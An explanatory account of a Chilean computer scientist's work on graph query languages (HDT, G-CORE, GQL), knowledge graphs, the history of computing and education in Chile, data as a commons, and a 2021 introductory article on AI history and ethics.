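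On DBpedia, HDT took 0.01 milliseconds to find the objects for a known subject and predicate, against 2.90 for RDF-3X, a specialised RDF database. RDF-3X was faster when only the subject was unknown, at 2.55 milliseconds against 8.31. These times exclude the dictionary, and for searches without a known subject the researchers had to store the triples in a different order. So the test compared ways of storing triples, and Fernández and colleagues did not present HDT as a complete database engine. The format also had no place for a triple's origin or date until Fernández, Martínez-Prieto, Polleres and a fourth author, working without Gutiérrez, extended it in *HDTQ*.

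### G-CORE

Most commercial graph databases use property graphs instead of RDF. In a property graph, nodes and edges can carry labels and values of their own, so a "knows" link between two people can record when they met. By the mid-2010s each vendor had its own query language. In 2014 the Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC) set up a task force to find a common direction. The LDBC is an association of companies and universities that designs performance tests for graph databases. *G-CORE* (Angles, Arenas and colleagues, 2017) presented the task force's result and appeared at the SIGMOD database conference in 2018. Its twelve authors came from universities and from companies including Neo4j, Oracle and SAP.

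Their first principle was that every query should return a graph. Languages such as Neo4j's Cypher mostly returned tables, so a second query could not run on the result of the first. A G-CORE query has a MATCH part, which finds all the ways a pattern fits the data, and a CONSTRUCT part, which builds a new graph from the matches. The second principle was to treat paths as data. A stored path has its own identity and can have a label and values, such as a trust score.

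A long example in the article combines the two. John Doe wants to go to a Wagner opera and needs an introduction to someone in his city who likes Wagner, preferably through people who talk to each other.

1. The first query adds to every "knows" link the number of messages the two people have exchanged.
2. The second gives each link a cost of 1/(1 + messages) and finds the cheapest path from John to each Wagner lover. Three links with four messages each cost 0.6 in total, which is less than one link with no messages. The query leaves out anyone employed at Acme, since John does not want his colleagues to know, and stores the paths it finds.
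3. The third looks at the first friend on each stored path and counts. Both paths start with Peter, so Peter gets a score of 2.

Each step queries the graph that the previous one produced.

Listing every path can also make a query take impossibly long. If a route splits in two and rejoins thirty times in a row, there are 2³⁰ paths from one end to the other, over a billion, and a graph with cycles can have infinitely many. G-CORE therefore does not list all paths. A query can return the shortest or lowest-weight ones, or a single graph of all nodes and links that lie on any path. In the example, that graph has only 91 nodes and 120 links.

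The designers also let paths visit the same node more than once, which makes the search easier. Mendelzon and Peter Wood had shown in 1995 that finding a path whose labels fit a given pattern can be NP-complete if the path may not repeat a node. Under these rules, the time to evaluate any fixed G-CORE query grows at most polynomially with the size of the data. As with SPARQL, this bound does not cover how the time grows with the length of the query.

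Angles and colleagues draw on Gutiérrez's earlier work in one detail. They suggest a restriction to stop the order of optional patterns from changing the answer. It is like the one on well-designed SPARQL patterns, and they cite the 2009 article by Pérez, Arenas and Gutiérrez for it. Arenas was on the task force too, so even this detail cannot be credited to Gutiérrez alone.

### What GQL took from it

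GQL is the first international standard language for property graphs. ISO and IEC published it in April 2024 as *Information technology — Database languages — GQL*. SQL/PGQ, an extension of SQL published in 2023, uses the same notation for graph patterns.

Several accounts name G-CORE among the influences. Szárnyas, Bebee and colleagues (2023), in *The Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC)*, write that it influenced both languages. Plantikow (2023), in *GQL V1 Overview*, lists it with SQL, Cypher, PGQL and GSQL as a model for GQL's syntax. Neither source is independent, since Plantikow and three of the LDBC authors helped design G-CORE. But *MGQL* (2026), a formal study of GQL, includes G-CORE among the languages whose ideas the standard was meant to unify. Neo4j's *Creating the GQL database language standard* names openCypher, GSQL, PGQL and SQL in its summary of the sources, but not G-CORE.

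G-CORE's influence does not seem to have extended to its two main principles. GQL still turns matches into tables, and *GQL and SQL/PGQ* calls this lack of composition the main limitation of current graph languages. *Transforming Shape Schemas with Composable Property-Graph Queries* (2026) describes G-CORE as an inspiration for GQL but uses G-CORE itself, because GQL queries cannot yet be composed. GQL also lacks stored paths. In the data model that *Graph Pattern Matching in GQL and SQL/PGQ* (Deutsch, Francis and colleagues, 2021) sets out for the two standards, a query can match a path, but the graph contains only nodes and edges.

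Gutiérrez's own contribution to GQL was probably small. The G-CORE article lists its authors alphabetically and does not specify what each contributed. Four of them, Plantikow, Tobias Lindaaker, Oskar van Rest and Hannes Voigt, also co-wrote the article by Deutsch and colleagues, a joint work by eighteen members of the standards committee and the LDBC. Gutiérrez did not, and Szárnyas and colleagues do not name him among the LDBC's three official liaisons to the committee.

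### Two works called "Knowledge Graphs"

In 2021, Gutiérrez co-authored two works with the same title. One is a survey by eighteen authors, led by his DCC colleague Aidan Hogan, which appeared in ACM Computing Surveys and, in a longer version, as a book. It defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations between them as edges. This definition covers both RDF and property graphs. The survey is a technical introduction that uses an imaginary Chilean tourist board as its example. It explains how to build, query and correct such a graph, and how to derive new facts from it using logical rules or machine learning.

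Gutiérrez also wrote a short history of knowledge graphs with Juan Sequeda for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Google made the term "knowledge graph" popular in 2012, but Gutiérrez and Sequeda argue that the idea came from a much older effort to combine data and knowledge. People had thought of data as marks on some material, with no meaning of their own, and of knowledge as something in minds and language. Digital computers brought the two together. The article follows them through five periods: the first computers in the 1950s and 1960s, the foundations laid in the 1970s (such as the relational model), the expert systems and object-oriented databases of the 1980s, the arrival of the Web in the 1990s, and the very large collections of data since 2000. It also includes attempts that failed commercially, because later systems reused their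 ideas.

In 2021, Gutiérrez, Sequeda and Arenas also gave a SIGMOD tutorial, *Querying in the Age of Graph Databases and Knowledge Graphs*. It starts with the same historical question, why these systems became popular, and then presents a common view of their data models. The rest covers three kinds of query: those about a node's surroundings, the connections between nodes, and the structure of the whole graph.

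## What has he written on Chile's technological history, data and AI?

Besides his history of knowledge graphs, Gutiérrez has written about how computing, engineering and education developed in Chile. His stated aim is to help explain why science and technology developed differently in rich and poor countries. In his work on computing, he mostly looks for local preparation that other accounts overlooked.

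### Computing before and after the coup

Some accounts date Chilean computing from the free-market policies of the military dictatorship that took power in 1973. Baeza-Yates co-wrote one of them in 1995. The historian Eden Medina later showed that important developments had already taken place between 1964 and 1973, mainly in the state. Juan Álvarez and Gutiérrez cover a longer period in *History of Computing in Chile, 1961–1982* (2012), and bring in the universities and private companies. They divide the period according to changes in computing itself, not changes of government:

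- **1961–1965.** State agencies used computers for administration and universities used them for scientific calculation. The two groups had different machines and little contact with each other.
- **1966–1975.** General-purpose computers such as the IBM System/360 could do both kinds of work. In 1968 the state created a national computing company, ECOM, whose first director had run the computer centre of the Universidad de Chile. That year the university also began a three-year programme to train computer programmers, the first of its kind in Chile, and in 1975 it opened one of the country's first two computer science departments.
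- **1976–1982.** Computing spread to banks and smaller companies, and the first Chileans with foreign doctorates in the subject came home.

The number of computers in the country grew as follows. The figures from 1973 on are approximate.

| Year | Computers |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 |
| 1965 | 14 |
| 1968 | 32 |
| 1971 | 57 |
| 1973 | 80 |
| 1974 | 120 |
| 1975 | 330 |

These numbers partly support the older view, since the steepest rise came after the coup, when the dictatorship lifted import tariffs for two months in 1974. But there were far too few people to run the new machines, so ECOM and three universities organised a national training plan in 1975. Much of the expertise needed for the computers that market policy brought in therefore came from institutions that predated the coup.

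Álvarez and Gutiérrez conclude that there was "a certain continuity" despite the political turmoil, mainly in equipment, applications and training. But for many of the people involved, the break was sharp. The military fired ECOM staff who sympathised with the previous government, and the officers it put in charge of the universities dismissed academics in many fields. The intelligence service used computers to keep records on opposition groups, while the Catholic Church set up a database of human rights violations in 1979 to help lawyers with their cases. Álvarez and Gutiérrez add that nobody had yet completed a systematic evaluation of the coup's effect on Chilean computing, so their conclusion about continuity is provisional.

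### The "electronic brain"

Chile's first digital computer, an IBM 1401 at the Valparaíso customs office, attracted almost no attention in December 1961, but the first university computer made the front page. The university machine, a German ER-56 nicknamed "Lorenzo" after its manufacturer, Standard Elektrik Lorenz, cost the Universidad de Chile about 400,000 dollars. Its main memory held 3,000 seven-digit numbers.

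In *El primer computador universitario en Chile* (2012), Álvarez and Gutiérrez try to explain the difference between the customs office's computer and the university's ER-56. The customs office treated its computer as a better punched-card machine. At the university, engineers and scientists had been discussing since 1959 what a computer could do for research and for the country. They presented the ER-56 at a large press conference in January 1963. *El Mercurio* reported that the "electronic brain" could think and memorise, and the magazine *Ercilla* added that it composed music and diagnosed illnesses. Three months later, a fault in the tape reader spoiled the computer's count of the municipal election results, and a satirical magazine published a mock interview in which the "brain" apologised.

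Engineers used the computer mainly to study river flows, roads, electricity demand and how buildings behave in earthquakes, and at least 22 engineering theses relied on it. The staff also wrote several small programming languages because the machine's own code was awkward to work in. Álvarez and Gutiérrez see this group as the beginning of computing research in Chile. When the engineering faculty proposed a degree in computing in 1964, several deans opposed it, and the university approved a degree in mathematical engineering instead.

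### What made Cybersyn possible

Salvador Allende's socialist government began Cybersyn in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. The project was meant to coordinate Chile's growing number of state companies using factory data sent by telex and processed by computer. The military coup of September 1973 ended it, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*.

In a 2022 journal article and a Spanish companion essay, *El proyecto Cybersyn*, Álvarez and Gutiérrez dispute the common view that Cybersyn, which newspapers abroad have called a socialist internet, consisted of foreign geniuses' ideas brought to Chile. They start from the economist César Hidalgo's claim that technical knowledge is hard to move between groups of people, and that the transfer fails if the receiving group is unprepared. If he is right, Chile must already have had people who could understand and build such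 a system when Beer arrived.

The best evidence comes from ECOM, the main source of Cybersyn's managers, engineers and technicians. Its staff had the skill to quickly move Cyberstride, the software that processed the factory data, from IBM computers to a Burroughs machine. The evidence from the State Bank is more indirect. In 1969 the bank opened Chile's first teleprocessing network, with 89 terminals, which helped it manage about a million savings accounts across the country. Álvarez and Gutiérrez argue that Cybersyn's telex network would have been unthinkable without earlier experience of this kind, but their essay names no engineer who worked on both networks.

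Beer's ideas had also reached Chile before he arrived. His field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Raúl Espejo, one of the project's Chilean leaders, recalled that several team members had discovered Beer's work through one of his books in the late 1960s.

Álvarez and Gutiérrez admit that it is hard to say how fundamental all this was. The evidence on ECOM makes it likely that Cybersyn depended on Chilean expertise, but it is much harder to tell from a history of institutions and equipment how much of the design came from Chile.

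They also think that comparisons with the internet confuse the internet, a physical network with rules for routing data, with the Web, a space of information that runs on top of it. Cybernet, the project's communications network, used telex machines that had sat unused in a government office. In concept it resembled the Web, because it was supposed to let people exchange information without going through a hierarchy. In practice companies communicated very little with each other, partly for technical reasons and partly because of the network's design and its users' habits.

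The essay describes the software and networks of the time as a peak that Chile took many years to reach again. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the continuity described in the 2012 article. Both accounts can be true if the number of computers and trained people kept growing while the state gave up its most ambitious projects.

### Education and social class

Gutiérrez's work on education looks at differences between classes within Chile rather than differences between countries. In July 2011, the year of a large movement for education reform, he published the essay *El destino de los hijos de los pobres* ("The fate of the children of the poor"). In it, he argues that Chileans have been having much the same dispute since independence.

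The patriots of 1810 wanted education for everyone. Camilo Henríquez thought a republic needed citizens who knew their rights, and Manuel de Salas wanted to put science and the productive trades at the centre of the curriculum. The national institute they planned would have taught craftsmen and miners alongside lawyers and priests, and would have made a special effort to include the poor and indigenous people.

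A different model took over from the 1830s. Its main thinkers were Andrés Bello, the first rector of the Universidad de Chile, and the scientist Ignacio Domeyko. In 1842 Domeyko proposed primary instruction for the poor, who worked with their hands, and higher instruction for the class that would govern. Bello wrote that teaching the poor more than they needed would be useless and even harmful.

Gutiérrez quotes both men at length, so there is little doubt that they planned different schooling for different classes. It is harder to say why the earlier plan failed. Gutiérrez mostly blames the oligarchy and the Church, but he also mentions a lack of teachers and materials, which would have held back even a sympathetic government. His view of Bello was not entirely negative. The following year, he and Álvarez took the subtitle of their article on the Lorenzo from Bello's speech at the university's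 inauguration, about knowledge spreading like light from a hearth.

The fullest version of the argument is in *Educación superior y segregación social en Chile*, a set of course notes by Gutiérrez, López and Ruiz-Schneider (2019). Their central claim is that class segregation "orders" the whole system of higher education, although segregation by gender, ethnic group and region exists too. They therefore count technical training as higher education, arguing that a history of universities alone would leave out workers and the poor. They also look at how some subjects gained prestige while others came to seem minor or merely technical. In their view, much of today's debate takes place among educated elites discussing other people's children.

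The book follows this pattern up to the 2018 reforms, which it discusses under the heading "segregation 2.0". *El post-neoliberalismo*, a separate version of one chapter, covers continuity and change in the education model from 1990 to 2010, after the dictatorship. According to its author note, Gutiérrez also has a master's degree in history and is a former member of the university's senate.

Gutiérrez's CV lists five books in this area:

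| Year | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | F. Gutiérrez | The people who shaped science in Chile |
| 2011 | None | Education, science and the arts, 1797–1843 |
| 2012 | None | Two centuries of disputes over models of education |
| 2019 | M. López, C. Ruiz-Schneider | Higher education and social segregation |
| 2022 | B. Armijo | The origins of engineering education and the profession |

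The 2011 book's subtitle describes the period as one of revolution and counter-revolution in ideas and policies. The 2012 book's title is a question about whether Chile is to eliminate social segregation or reproduce it. He has also written with Armijo about engineers who served as members of parliament and ministers between 1810 and 1973.

### Data beyond human scale

In *Data, Science and Society* (2017), notes for a talk given mostly to librarians in London, Gutiérrez objects to the terms "data deluge" and "big data". He says both make data sound like an outside force, when people produce it and can decide what to do with it.

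Gutiérrez does think that data has brought something new. In 1935 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset complained that there were too many books for anyone to absorb, but a person could still read any one of them. Gutiérrez argues that even a single dataset may be impossible for a person to understand, and that the number of datasets is almost endless. He puts the limit of what a person can understand somewhere between gigabytes, the size of a film, and terabytes.

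Size alone is a poor guide to whether people can understand data, though. His example for the terabyte is the US Library of Congress, whose books people can read one at a time, so it illustrates Ortega's problem better than the new one. A table of sensor readings can be much smaller and still mean nothing to a person without software. His stronger point is that people need tools to understand the data at all.

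Gutiérrez compares the role of data in the virtual world to that of atoms in the material world, and calls the science of data the chemistry of the virtual world. He repeats the comparison in the slides for another talk, *Datos como materia prima esencial en el siglo XXI*, where he also describes massive data as a new world that changes how humans relate to their surroundings.

This leads him to ask who should control data. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Data seems to qualify because copying it costs almost nothing, so many governments and international bodies have concentrated on open access. Gutiérrez considers this only a first step, because few people can afford to store, clean and analyse a huge dataset, even if anyone is free to download it.

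He therefore proposes treating the whole cycle of collecting, storing, processing and using data as a commons, a resource that a group shares and has to look after. Following Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, he asks whether people share the benefits and upkeep fairly, whether they use the resource well, and whether it will last. He identifies a real weakness in open-data policies, but his proposal remains a framework. He doesn't say in either talk who would pay for the computers or what rules would bind the companies that own them.

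### Has data replaced the computer at the centre?

In 1973 Charles Bachman, a pioneer of databases, received the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In his lecture he compared the change he wanted in computing to the one Copernicus made in astronomy. Fifty years later, Gutierrez (2023), in *A Copernican Revolution in Data*, argued that the change had gone much further than Bachman's own field. The argument runs as follows:

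1. Computing used to revolve around the machine. Bachman wanted data at the centre, with the computer as its servant.
2. Database systems began to put this into practice, although in the late 1980s most research still dealt with the performance and security of isolated systems.
3. In the 1990s the Web connected data across the world. In 1998 a group of leading database researchers wrote that it "changes everything".
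4. In the 2000s and 2010s, cheap sensors, storage and processing drew almost everyone into producing and using data. By 2018 another such group could write that data was "at the center of everything".
5. Bachman's insight therefore applies to human affairs as well as to technology.

The first four steps are a plausible history of the database field. The last is weaker because nearly all the evidence for it comes from reports in which database researchers assess their own field. They have good reason to find data central, but showing that it is central to human affairs in general would require evidence from outside the field.

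*On new data sources for the production of official statistics* (2020), written three years earlier, uses the same episode to make nearly the opposite point. In that paper, the old Earth-centred astronomy stands for feeding observations into a complicated calculation without understanding them. The revolution, which ended with Newton's law of gravitation, brought in a theory that explained the observations. On this reading, putting data at the centre could be a step back towards the old astronomy.

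This objection barely affects Bachman's original proposal, which concerned how programmers should organise their work, but it matters more for the wider conclusion. Gutiérrez's position on meaning is fairly close to the statisticians'. In the 2017 talk he said that data always presupposes a context, usually unstated, and that people can later read a photograph in ways the photographer never intended. If context matters that much, it is less obvious that data alone should be at the centre.

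Gutiérrez ends the essay by worrying that the discipline's borders are no longer clear, that other fields claim data management as their own without fully understanding it, and that profitable technologies such as AI obscure what should drive database research. He also thinks that database researchers share responsibility for how society uses data. He had submitted the essay to the Alberto Mendelzon Workshop, named after his early co-author. The reviewers liked it but considered it out of scope.

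His final concern is Latin America, and he mentions threatened datasets in indigenous languages and a region's control over its own data. He has worked on educational tools for Mapuzugun, the language of the Mapuche people, and has written a paper with Leandro De Brasi on online deliberation. In 2022 he worked on the Constitutional Convention's digital platform and, with López and Ruiz-Schneider, published a history of education in Chile's constitutions since 1810.

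### The 2021 article on AI

Gutiérrez's main text on artificial intelligence is an introduction for general readers that he wrote in 2021 with Andrés Abeliuk, an assistant professor at the DCC. It predates ChatGPT, and the newest language model in its timeline is Google's BERT, from 2018.

In *Historia y evolución de la inteligencia artificial*, Abeliuk and Gutiérrez describe two traditions in AI. In symbolic AI, people write down knowledge as symbols and rules, and the program searches for a solution. An early symbolic program, from 1956, found proofs in logic by using rules of thumb to avoid trying every combination of steps. In connectionist AI, a network of artificial neurons learns from examples, so nobody has to supply the rules.

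The board game Go shows why the second approach gained ground. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn and a Go player about 300, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 810,000 sequences in chess and 8.1 billion in Go. Symbolic search alone could not handle that many, and the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 relied on neural networks. One estimate put the cost of the computing power needed to repeat the experiments at 35 million dollars. Neural networks can also pick up biases from their training data, and their decisions are harder to explain than those of a program that follows written rules.

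On Chile, the article distinguishes between using AI and doing research on it. Many companies and university groups were applying established methods, but few groups published regularly in AI journals or conferences. The article picks out four:

- IALab at the Universidad Católica, strongest in computer vision and robotics.
- A group in electrical engineering at the Universidad de Chile, working on robotics, vision and signal processing.
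- ReLeLa at the DCC, which worked on AI and language.
- A new group at the Universidad de Concepción, for robotics and systems of several interacting agents.

It also notes that most language technology was built for English. Jorge Pérez, Gutiérrez's co-author on SPARQL, had responded by releasing a free language model for Spanish with his students.

In the last part, on ethics, Abeliuk and Gutiérrez argue that AI projects should have to pass an ethical test, as biomedical research does. They then list questions under six headings: the economy, society, human beings, the environment, security and military uses, and superintelligence. They ask how people will distribute the wealth that machines create, who will decide what intelligent machines are for, and how far it is permissible to join machines to human biology. They also ask what rights and duties superintelligent machines would have,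 who would be responsible for them, and which decisions about human affairs people would let them make.

They answer none of these questions, and Abeliuk may have influenced the choice of topics as much as Gutiérrez did. For instance, the reference under superintelligence is to a 2021 paper in which Abeliuk and others use computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine. Gutiérrez did not co-write that paper, and the questions in the joint article do not commit him to its conclusion or to any particular AI policy.
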